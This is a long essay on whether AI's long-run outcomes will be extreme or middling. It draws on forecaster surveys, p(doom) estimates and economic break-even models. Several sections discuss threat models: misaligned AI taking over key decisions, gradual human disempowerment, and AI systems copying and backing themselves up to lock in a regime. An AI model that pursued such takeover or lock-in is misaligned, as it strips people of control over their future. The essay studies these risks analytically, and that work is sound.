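The argument from bottlenecks is also weakest for AI companies. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and doctors before it can use a new system, but an AI company that uses its own agents for research needs few outside approvals, and its staff are eager to try them. AI could therefore improve rapidly inside the companies that build it, even if the rest of the economy changes slowly. The case for safety would then depend on the guide's separate claim that people can keep control of AI without aligning it, and that doing so is not particularly hard. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that someone can accept their economic argument without accepting this claim.

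Narayanan, in the slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, expects transformative effects "over decades" and says that everything about work will change yet mostly stay the same. He and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. A LessWrong critic, in *ai is not normal technology*, expects these predictions to fail, but thinks the pair are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The critic objects that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

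### Partial alignment

A middling world could also arise without institutions holding AI back. In the essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, Lovre departs from the all-or-nothing story common on LessWrong and expects the future to look more like the present, which is a compromise between many people with different aims.

Lovre gives four reasons. Weaker AI systems will have changed the world, and probably made it more resilient, before any system can permanently disempower humanity. AI abilities are uneven, so an AI that is superhuman at mathematics may not be superhuman at anything else. Trade with AI systems may be easier than people suppose. Finally, alignment may be fairly easy, but humanity is unlikely to use it for anything as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought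 longer.

The last reason is the most important because it leads to a middling world even if the engineers succeed. An AI that faithfully does what people ask will give them a future only as good as their requests, and most people don't ask for the best possible use of the universe. The hope for trade is less secure because it requires people to have something that AI systems want and can't get more easily elsewhere. Lovre would therefore give much more attention to AI welfare, partly to show future systems that humans want to cooperate.

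Commenters on the forum post *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* disagree about what would happen if engineers only partly succeeded at aligning AI. One thinks most misaligned systems would leave no people alive, because "person" is a complicated concept that a flawed goal is unlikely to preserve. If so, human survival would be strong evidence that alignment had succeeded. Another sees full alignment as a tiny target surrounded by a wide area of near misses, in which people live but lose something important.

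Their disagreement comes down to two numbers. Let *a* be the probability of full alignment and *k* the probability that people survive if alignment falls short. The chance that a surviving humanity lives with a misaligned AI is then

(1 − a)k / [a + (1 − a)k].

If *a* is 50 percent and *k* is 5 percent, this chance is about 5 percent. If *a* is 5 percent and *k* is 30 percent, it is 85 percent. Neither participant measured these numbers, and no one knows how to.

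A world where people survive under a misaligned AI might not be middling, either. The participant who expects near misses fears they would cause enormous suffering, because losing even one or two important values could make life bad. Partial alignment would therefore lead to middling worlds only if value is not too fragile.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of the future without any AI system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible but perhaps more important reason is that all of these systems need human labour and thought to run. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and most consumers have money because they do useful work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and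 officials, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living followers to spread it.

If AI does the work, these ties weaken, whether or not any AI wants power. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. The same might be true of a government that lived on taxes from AI companies.

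Attempts to fix one system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs. This solves an economic problem, but the citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. AI companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and changing public opinion, which helps them grow richer. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the economy, the state and culture cannot be relied on to keep one another in check.

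They distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less influence over what happens. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but remain marginal in the countries around them. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford to live.

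Relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have no influence, is a good example of a middling world. Someone who compared it with life today might be pleased, but Kulveit and colleagues see it as an enormous loss of human potential. They also argue that it might not last, because people without influence could not protect their comfort.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse. It describes society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but real people notice what is happening to them and organise. How they respond also depends on what they believe. A sound bank will fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before the AI exists, which Jedlička calls a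 social singularity.

Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance but argue that the same pressures would weaken it. Jedlička is right that they cannot just assume it will fail. Resistance makes more futures possible, so it counts against any confident forecast of a single outcome. But some of those futures lead to serious conflict, so resistance doesn't show that a middling world would be stable.

### Dividing the universe

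In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi give two general arguments against Dichotomy. The first is that humanity might survive and spread through space, with different groups controlling different regions. This argument applies even if the best use of resources is vastly better than any other.

Let *s* be the share of resources controlled by a group that aims at the best, and let *e* be the value that everyone else gets from each unit of resources, as a fraction of the maximum. The future then achieves this fraction of its potential:

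V = s + (1 − s)e.

If the first group holds 30 percent and everyone else's efforts are a thousandth as valuable, V is 0.3007, meaning the future reaches about 30 percent of its potential. If the others' efforts are half as valuable, it reaches 65 percent. If the others create suffering, so that *e* is −0.5, V is −0.05, which is slightly worse than nothing.

The first group's share could be anything from zero to 100 percent, and people could change it through negotiation, law or persuasion. That contradicts Dichotomy, which rules out any such influence. Individuals can divide their resources too. Even a permanent dictator might spend some on personal pleasures, some on a mistaken ideal and some on what is actually good.

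Dividing space among groups with different values produces a middling future only if someone with a sizeable share aims at the best outcome. If the ideal is so specific that its supporters control only a thousandth of space, and everyone else's efforts are worth almost nothing, the future is still nearly worthless. If all the groups eventually agree on what is best, the future is near-best however they divide space. Division leads to a middling future when power is dispersed and serious moral disagreement lasts, and both seem quite possible.

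### Averaging over theories

MacAskill and Assadi's second general argument is based on uncertainty about which theory of the future's value is right. Suppose you think there is an even chance that the future is all-or-nothing, in which case it will be worth 0 or 100 with equal probability. Otherwise, every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The chance of a value between 10 and 90 is zero under the all-or-nothing theory and 80 percent under the other, so your overall forecast is the average, 40 percent. Even if you were 80 percent confident in the all-or-nothing theory, the chance would still be 16 percent. A strongly two-peaked forecast therefore requires great confidence in an all-or-nothing theory.

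The calculation assumes that 100 means the same thing in both theories, and defenders of Dichotomy can deny this. If the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest, perhaps the best future is also worth far more than it would be on the other theory. Suppose that on the all-or-nothing theory the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1,000, while on the other theory it is worth between 0 and 10. With equal confidence in each theory, you have a 25 percent chance of 1,000 and a 75 percent chance of 10 or less. The middle is empty again, because 10 is 1 percent of the maximum.

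Whether the objection works depends on how to compare value between moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed method. One approach assumes that all theories give the same importance to some ordinary event, such as stubbing a toe. The best future can then be worth far more on one theory than on another. Another approach assumes that all theories agree on the gap in value between the best future and a worthless one. The stakes are then equal by definition, and many possible futures still have middling value.

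Another problem with the first approach is that it favors ever more extreme theories. If a theory deserves extra weight because, on that theory, the best use of resources is a thousand times better than typical uses, then a theory on which it is a hundred thousand times better deserves even more weight, and so on to ten billion and beyond. Unless your confidence in these theories falls as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme ones dominate and the expected value of the best future grows without limit.

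Even on the high-stakes theory, dividing resources would produce middling outcomes, since a group with 30 percent of space could produce 300 of the possible 1,000. Some of the uncertainty is also about facts, such as whether societies will converge on similar values. The objection doesn't apply to factual uncertainty, because we can average over it without comparing moral theories. Together these points make it hard to justify confidence in Dichotomy, but they don't show how probable the middle is. That depends on the forecasts that go into the average.

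### Lock-in or drift

A mixed world could still be a temporary stage. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance per decade of tipping irreversibly into a near-best or a nearly worthless state. It would have a 50 percent chance of lasting almost 700 years, which is long enough to matter to anyone alive today. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A mixed world can last for the millions of years that concern MacAskill and Assadi only if its chance of tipping falls almost to zero.

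Lock-in could make it fall that far. MacAskill and Assadi use the term for a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and they describe two ways lock-in could happen.

One way a middling world could last is by using AI to enforce its institutions. Human governments change because rulers die, officials lose faith and later generations reinterpret the law. An AI system that enforced a constitution could make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places and reload the original to check that its goals had not changed. Someone who controlled the whole world could use such a system to preserve a form of government indefinitely. Temporary power might be enough, since a dictator who was secure for only ten years could use that time to find ways of staying in power for another twenty, and then use AI developed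 during those twenty years to stay permanently.

The second depends on whether territory in space is easy to defend. An attacker would have to cross light-years and hit specific targets. Defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or credibly threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to gain. If these advantages let a group hold a star system against a much stronger enemy, the first division of space could last indefinitely, and so could each group's values. No one has experience of such conflicts, so this is an educated guess about future technology.

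AI enforcement could preserve a superb, terrible or mixed world equally well. Defensible territory favours a mixed world more, because it helps different groups survive. It would also reduce the pressure on them to become ruthless, since a group that cannot conquer its neighbours gains less by trying.

People who expect mixed worlds to drift disagree about the direction. Bostrom suggested that good enough civilisations might improve towards the best. In the forum discussion of partial alignment, another participant expects most dystopias to end in human extinction fairly quickly, because people would be a burden to anyone competing ruthlessly for power. The original post gives arguments on both sides. Groups that value conquest may spread faster than peaceful ones, but cooperative groups trust one another and waste less effort on internal fights.

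The outcome may depend on timing. The pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe would begin on Earth as soon as AI could replace most human work, while defensible territory in other star systems would come later. If people still had influence when lock-in arrived, a mixed world with many human values represented in it could become permanent, but if they had already lost their influence, lock-in would make that loss permanent.

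## How much probability do forecasters give to the middle?

Most polls about AI risk measure only how likely people think a disaster is. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks AI researchers to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, so its surveys also show how much probability the researchers give to outcomes between disaster and great success.

In October 2023 the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered most of them $50 to take part. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15 percent. The survey asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then gave the probability of five kinds of overall impact on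 humanity "in the long run". The 2,704 people who answered this question gave the following figures:

| Long-run impact on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 5% |

On average, researchers put 68 percent on the three middle outcomes. This suggests that most of them did not expect AI to bring paradise or extinction in the ordinary sense of those words. It is much weaker evidence about Dichotomy, because a future at the top of the survey's scale could be near the bottom of MacAskill and Assadi's. An example is a future in which the Solar System flourishes but the rest of the universe is wasted.

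The average could also combine two very different groups. It would be 68 percent if everyone put 68 percent on the middle, or if 68 percent of people put everything there and the rest put everything on the extremes. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 64 percent of respondents gave at least some probability to both extremes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 percent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave extremely good ones at least a 5 percent chance. Most respondents were therefore unsure which way things would go, but someone who believed in Dichotomy would be unsure in the same way.

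The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, approves of wide uncertainty but thinks expecting a middling or neutral outcome "makes little sense". The 21 percent for "more or less neutral" is odd if respondents meant that machines could outdo people at everything without changing their lives much. It is easier to understand if they were imagining large benefits and harms that roughly cancel out.

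Earlier surveys gave similar results. In 2016 the median researcher gave extremely good outcomes a 20 percent chance, twice the later figure, and extremely bad ones 5 percent, the same as the later figure. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean probability for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the project, still described its results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 figures show what researchers thought less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

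### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has much newer forecasts. Since June 2025, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry, along with members of the public and "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

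LEAP's best-known scenarios describe how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Experts estimated what share of the panel would later pick each scenario as the closest match to what happened. The average estimate was 23 percent for the rapid scenario and 28 percent for the slow one, which left about half for moderate progress. *Introducing LEAP* first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and the institute corrected the report after critics noticed. The figures concern AI's abilities, and either rapid or slow progress could end in triumph, ruin or something in between.

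The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of the size of AI's impact by 2040, on a scale that Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average, the experts put 35 percent on a "technology of the century" like electricity, 24 percent on a "technology of the millennium" like agriculture, and 11 percent on the top level, comparable to the rise of humans. That leaves about 30 percent for something smaller. The scale does not separate good effects from bad ones, but utopia and extinction would presumably both be at the top level. If so, the experts gave the two extremes together no more than about 11 percent by 2040, though they might still expect one of them later.

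In the next round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The forecast for 2100 was 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

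These answers suggest that the experts give substantial probability to outcomes between a safe world and a ruined one, since they thought a serious AI disaster more likely than not but a global catastrophe unlikely. They also gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight largest democracies would turn authoritarian by 2040 if progress were rapid. That would be a grave loss, but most people would survive it. Humanity might also recover from a catastrophe that killed a tenth of its population, so even the 10 percent figure is not an estimate of existential catastrophe.

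In a later round on AI's benefits, forecasters expected rapid progress to add ten years to life expectancy and prevent over a million deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate. The title of the institute's report, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, fairly describes a middling world. But LEAP has mostly asked about particular events before 2050 or 2100. Forecasters who expect longer lives in 2050 may still think the long-term future will be superb or worthless.

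### What a single number leaves out

Two estimates from people who work on AI safety received far more attention than any of these surveys. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. He adds in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) that he is "not claiming precision". The figure reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he thinks nobody will settle until it is too late to change course. He wants a pause in AI development now.

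In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he gave the estimate after his colleague Jacob Coxon publicly resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but, according to Axios, he also said it still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

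The two estimates are compatible. Hubinger's has a deadline and is only a lower bound, so someone could accept both if they thought most of the danger comes after 2036. But Irving disagrees with the LEAP experts, because he gives a much higher probability to a much worse event.

Neither estimate measures how good the future would be if people survived, so subtracting p(doom) from 100 percent does not give the chance of success. In the AI Impacts survey, the average respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 9 percent chance and extremely good outcomes 23 percent. The remaining 68 percent, about three quarters of the probability not given to extremely bad outcomes, went to outcomes in between.

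If Irving divided his remaining 50 percent in the same proportions, he would give about 13 percent to an extremely good future and 37 percent to the middle. If he held the all-or-nothing view instead, he would give nearly all of it to an extremely good future. His headline estimate and the case for preventing extinction would be the same either way, but he would have much reason to care about improving middling worlds only in the first case. The odds that company leaders quote also leave out how they would divide the remaining probability.

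### Two camps and two peaks

A poll of p(doom) may show many people near zero, many near 100 percent and few in between. This pattern shows that people disagree about how likely doom is. It isn't evidence for the all-or-nothing view, which is that outcomes between the extremes are unlikely.

A chart of a group's p(doom) estimates doesn't show how much probability its members give to the middle. Suppose everyone in a group gives a superb future 5 percent, but half give ruin 5 percent and a middling world 90 percent, while the other half give ruin 80 percent and a middling world 15 percent. The chart has two peaks, at 5 and 80 percent, although nobody thinks a superb future is likely. If every member instead held the all-or-nothing view and gave ruin and a superb future 50 percent each, the chart would have a single peak at 50 percent.

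Disagreement can be a reason to expect an extreme. If one camp were sure of ruin, the other were sure of a superb future, and you trusted them equally, your forecast would have a peak at each extreme. But you would need to see each camp's whole forecast, not just its p(doom), to know that this was the case.

The two peaks may also come from the way the poll groups its answers. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

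ln[p/(1 − p)].

A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 10 percent has about −2.2 and 90 percent has about 2.2. The log-odds are about −4.6 at 1 percent and −6.9 at 0.1 percent, and they have no upper or lower limit. This scale suits very small and very large probabilities because the difference between one in a hundred and one in a million is large, even though both are close to zero.

Suppose a poll offers four answers: below 10 percent, 10 to 50, 50 to 90, and above 90. On the log-odds scale, each middle answer covers a range of 2.2, while each end answer covers an infinite range. If people's log-odds follow a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 5, 33 percent of people will choose each end answer and 17 percent will choose each middle one. Their opinions form a single broad hump on the log-odds scale, even though the poll results look like two opposing camps.

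The same opinions have one peak on the log-odds scale and two on the ordinary probability scale. Both charts are valid, but because the number of peaks depends partly on the scale, a two-peaked chart doesn't show that there are two separate schools of thought. The five-outcome question has a similar problem, because "extremely good" has no upper limit and could include both a pleasant century and the best possible use of the universe.

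### Framing and track records

The AI Impacts results depend on how the question is asked. When the survey asked directly about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the mean answer was 16 percent. The five-outcome question produced only 9 percent for extremely bad outcomes, even though respondents were told to assume that very powerful AI would exist, which should have raised the figure. The mean answer was 19 percent for extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, even though this is only one way AI could cause such a disaster and so cannot be more probable than the total.

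The 68 percent that researchers gave to the three middle outcomes could partly reflect the form's design. People given five boxes may be inclined to put something in each, and someone with no opinion who divided 100 percent equally would put 60 percent on the middle three. A form that offered only "success" and "ruin" would have left no room for middle outcomes.

A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses in the AI Impacts FAQ, found an even larger effect. When they showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of the chance of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million would have written 0 or 1 percent on the ordinary form, and probably not 5. That is a reasonable point about the median, but it does not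 show which form better reflects what people believe, or whether most people have a definite belief to report.

Forecasters have a mixed track record on the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 percent. In November 2026, as Kahn reported, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

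The superforecasters' record gives some reason, though not a strong one, to put less weight on their low estimate of extinction risk, which was 0.38 percent by 2100 when Karger and colleagues asked in 2022. A person can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep control of it. The same caution applies to pessimists. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which three quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate, but accuracy about 2025 test scores is little evidence of good judgment about whether humanity will survive. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with excellent records on AI's abilities have done much worse on politics and culture, which will increasingly determine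 how AI turns out.

AI forecasters face the same difficulty. One model matched superforecasters on a standard set of questions in July 2026. In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported that four leading models gave a median 6 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the LEAP experts' figure. Individual answers ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that researchers still need to learn how well the models' forecasting skill carries over to less ordinary questions, and whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a very unusual question.

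Waiting will not do much to show which forecasters are right either. Suppose you are equally confident in two forecasters, one who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent and one who puts it at 0.1 percent. If humanity survives the ten years, the first forecaster gave that result a 90 percent chance and the second gave it 99.9 percent. Your confidence in the second should rise only from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

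## How much risk of catastrophe is it rational to accept?

People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe could still agree on how high it would have to be to make launching a superintelligence a mistake. This break-even risk depends on how good success would be, how bad catastrophe would be, and what would happen if nobody launched one.

### The break-even formula

Let success be worth G, catastrophe 0 and the fallback M. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the gamble has an expected value of (1 − p)G. It beats the fallback when (1 − p)G > M, which means

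p < 1 − M/G.

If success is worth 100, catastrophe 0 and the fallback 50, the break-even risk of catastrophe is 50 percent. With a fallback of 90, it is 10 percent. A fallback much worse than success can justify very high risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares 40 more years of life with 1,400 and gets a break-even risk of 97 percent.

Middling worlds matter to this calculation in two ways. One may be the fallback, but the launch itself may also produce one. Let q be the probability that it leads to a middling world worth m. The gamble is then worth (1 − p − q)G + qm, and the break-even risk becomes

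1 − M/G − q(1 − m/G).

Suppose again that success is worth 100 and the fallback 50, but that the launch has an even chance of producing a world worth 60. The break-even risk falls from 50 to 30 percent, because half the probability now goes to a result only ten points better than the fallback. But if the middling world replaces ruin rather than success, launching becomes more attractive, because p, the risk of ruin, falls by more than the break-even risk does.

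For someone who accepts Dichotomy, declining only postpones the gamble. If the later gamble has probability r of catastrophe, M is (1 − r)G and the break-even risk is r. If she thinks the later gamble (perhaps a rival's launch) would carry a 60 percent risk of catastrophe, she should accept a 55 percent risk today.

### Why caution needs a third outcome

The formula assumes that people care only about expected value. To allow for caution, the standard theory of rational choice gives each outcome a utility, u, and tells people to maximise expected utility. For a gamble between catastrophe and success, this is

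p·u(0) + (1 − p)·u(G) = u(0) + (1 − p)[u(G) − u(0)].

The expression in square brackets is positive for anyone who prefers success to catastrophe, and it doesn't depend on p. So if every option leads to one of these two outcomes, everyone should choose the option with the best chance of success.

Experimental economists use this result to stop participants' caution from distorting their experiments. They pay participants in tickets for a lottery with only two prizes, so each extra ticket raises the chance of winning the better prize by the same amount. *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* tested the method on people who were generally risk-averse about money and found that it made them significantly closer to risk-neutral. The theory therefore describes real behaviour at least roughly when the prizes are small, but this evidence doesn't extend to large ones.

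Attitudes to risk matter again once there is a third outcome, such as a secure fallback. If catastrophe has a utility of 0, the break-even risk is 1 − u(M)/u(G), where M is the value of the fallback and G is the value of success. The table shows this risk for a risk-neutral person and for a cautious one whose utility is the square root of an outcome's value, with success worth 100.

| Value of the fallback | Break-even risk, risk-neutral | Break-even risk, cautious |
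|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 68% |
| 25 | 75% | 50% |
| 50 | 50% | 29% |
| 90 | 10% | 5% |

The two people differ most when the fallback is 25. They come to agree as it approaches 0 or 100, because there are then effectively only two outcomes. The question of how cautious to be therefore matters mainly to people who believe a middling outcome could last.

### Wealth and longer lives

One good reason for caution is that extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) works out what this implies for AI that might make everyone rich or kill everyone. His calculation depends on how much people value being alive. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that they value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 or so they consume in a year.

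The answer also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by a number called relative risk aversion. If it is 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With today's consumption, c, set to 1 and death to 0, the two utility functions that fit the value of a year of life are

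u(c) = 6 + ln(c) and u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

Life today has a utility of 6 under both functions. Suppose AI would multiply consumption by fifty if it didn't kill everyone. Under the logarithmic function, success has a utility of 6 + ln(50), or about 9.9, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6/9.9, or about 39 percent. Under the other function, success has a utility of 6.98, so the break-even risk is about 14 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 1 − 6/7, which is still about 14 percent, because an average American already has six sevenths of all the utility that consumption could ever provide.

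In this example, consumption would stay flat without AI. Jones assumes that it would keep growing at 2 percent a year, which makes going without AI more attractive. With a relative risk aversion of 2, this growth halves the break-even risk for infinite consumption, from 14.3 to 7.1 percent. The next table gives the break-even risk for a single, immediate chance of extinction in three cases: AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year, AI that makes consumption infinite at once, and AI that raises growth to 10 percent and also halves the death rate.

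| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The case for taking large risks with AI is much stronger if it rests on medicine than on wealth, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan and changed nothing else, success would be worth twice as much as the fallback, and the break-even risk would be 50 percent.

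Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the risk a person should accept. If AI brings only wealth, she should accept less risk, because extinction would destroy more of what she cares about. If AI also halves the death rate, all those generations would live longer too, and Jones finds that the break-even risk can rise above 90 percent.

In another version of the model, people choose how long to run an AI that adds 10 percent to consumption each year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Because a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the gain. The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, and they should stop once it reaches ten years' consumption. With logarithmic utility that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the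 total chance of extinction has reached one in three. With a relative risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they shouldn't start at all, because even the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption. Jones made up the 1 and 2 percent figures to show how much a small change in the risk matters.

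In the model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is much worse than that, and Jones notes that their break-even risks would be lower. Believers in vastly better futures might argue that break-even risks should be higher, because the utility function puts far too low a limit on how good life can get. If AI could create experiences a thousand times better than any humans have had, present life would not be close to the best possible. But the same belief makes extinction a much greater loss, because humanity might otherwise reach such a future later and more safely.

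### The economics of p(doom)

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider more outcomes than Jones does. They begin with the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Call this p₁. If it arrives, there is a chance p₂ that it takes over the most important decisions, and then a chance p₃ that its goals are misaligned, which leads to doom. Even if its goals are right at first, there is a chance p₄ that it can't correct them when circumstances change, which leads to doom later. The total is

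p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

There are three ways to avoid doom. If transformative AI never arrives, growth continues much as before. If it arrives but people stay in charge, growth is faster, though slow human decisions prevent an explosion. Only an AI that takes over with the right goals and keeps them brings "cornucopia", or limitless abundance.

The same four probabilities determine how likely the two middling futures are. If all four are 50 percent, p(doom) is 19 percent, cornucopia has a 6 percent chance, and the middling futures have a combined 75 percent chance. If transformative AI is certain to arrive, has an 80 percent chance of taking over, and has a 10 percent chance of each kind of failure, p(doom) is 15 percent, but cornucopia has a 65 percent chance and the middling futures have only 20 percent.

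Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk a benevolent planner would accept. In their main case, relative risk aversion is 1.5, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year. The planner should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent. One passage in the paper mistakenly gives 0.0028 percent. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner should go ahead only if extinction were at least 196 years away. The highest acceptable immediate risk rises to 45 percent with logarithmic utility and falls to about 1 in 87,000 with a relative risk aversion of 2.

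The 0.28 percent figure is far below any of Jones's, mainly because it rests on the assumption that the minimum consumption needed for life to be worth living is extremely low. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Almost all the value of life then comes from having anything at all, and growth adds very little. A year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, or some $17 million for an average American, which is hard to reconcile with how people behave. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as Jones assumes, the same calculation gives a break-even risk of about 16 percent. The 0.28 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that only a nearly risk-free AI would be worth building.

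Their results on spending are more robust. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of all consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value for a year of life, the figure would still be about 80 percent. An economy that grows by 30 percent a year makes up an 87.5 percent loss in about seven years, and a seven-year delay is a small loss compared with a one in ten chance of losing everything, so these figures are less strange than they look. Spending a great deal on safety therefore makes sense even for someone who would accept the gamble if no safer option existed.

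### When survival itself is the gamble

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows people to be cautious even when the value assigned to each possible future already reflects everything that matters about it. The theory starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight r(P), where P is the probability of doing at least that well. The weight is P for a risk-neutral person and might be P to the power of 1.5 for a moderately cautious one. An even chance of 100 or 0 is then worth 50 to the first person and about 35 to the second, even though both value every additional point equally.

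Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs once argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Buchak (2020) disputes this in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Pettigrew later adopted Buchak's alternative theory, and in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) he concluded from it that a moderately cautious person who wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible should try to bring about a painless end to humanity.

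The argument compares four futures, measured in years of extremely happy human life:

- In the long happy future, ten billion people live wonderful lives at any one time for a billion years. It is worth 10¹⁹ and has a probability of 1 in 100,000.
- The long miserable future is just as long and just as bad, so it is worth −10¹⁹. Its probability is 1 in 10 million.
- Extinction within a century is worth 10,000, which is practically nothing on this scale, and has a probability of 1 in 100.
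- A mediocre future, worth 10¹¹, has nearly all the remaining probability.

The happy future is 100 times more likely than the miserable one, so survival is a very good bet for a risk-neutral person. For that person, cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life. The cautious person treats the chance of the happy future as only 1 in 32 million and the chance of the miserable one as 1 in 6.7 million, which gives misery nearly five times as much weight as happiness. The mediocre future is almost certain if humanity survives, but it is worth too little to make up the difference.

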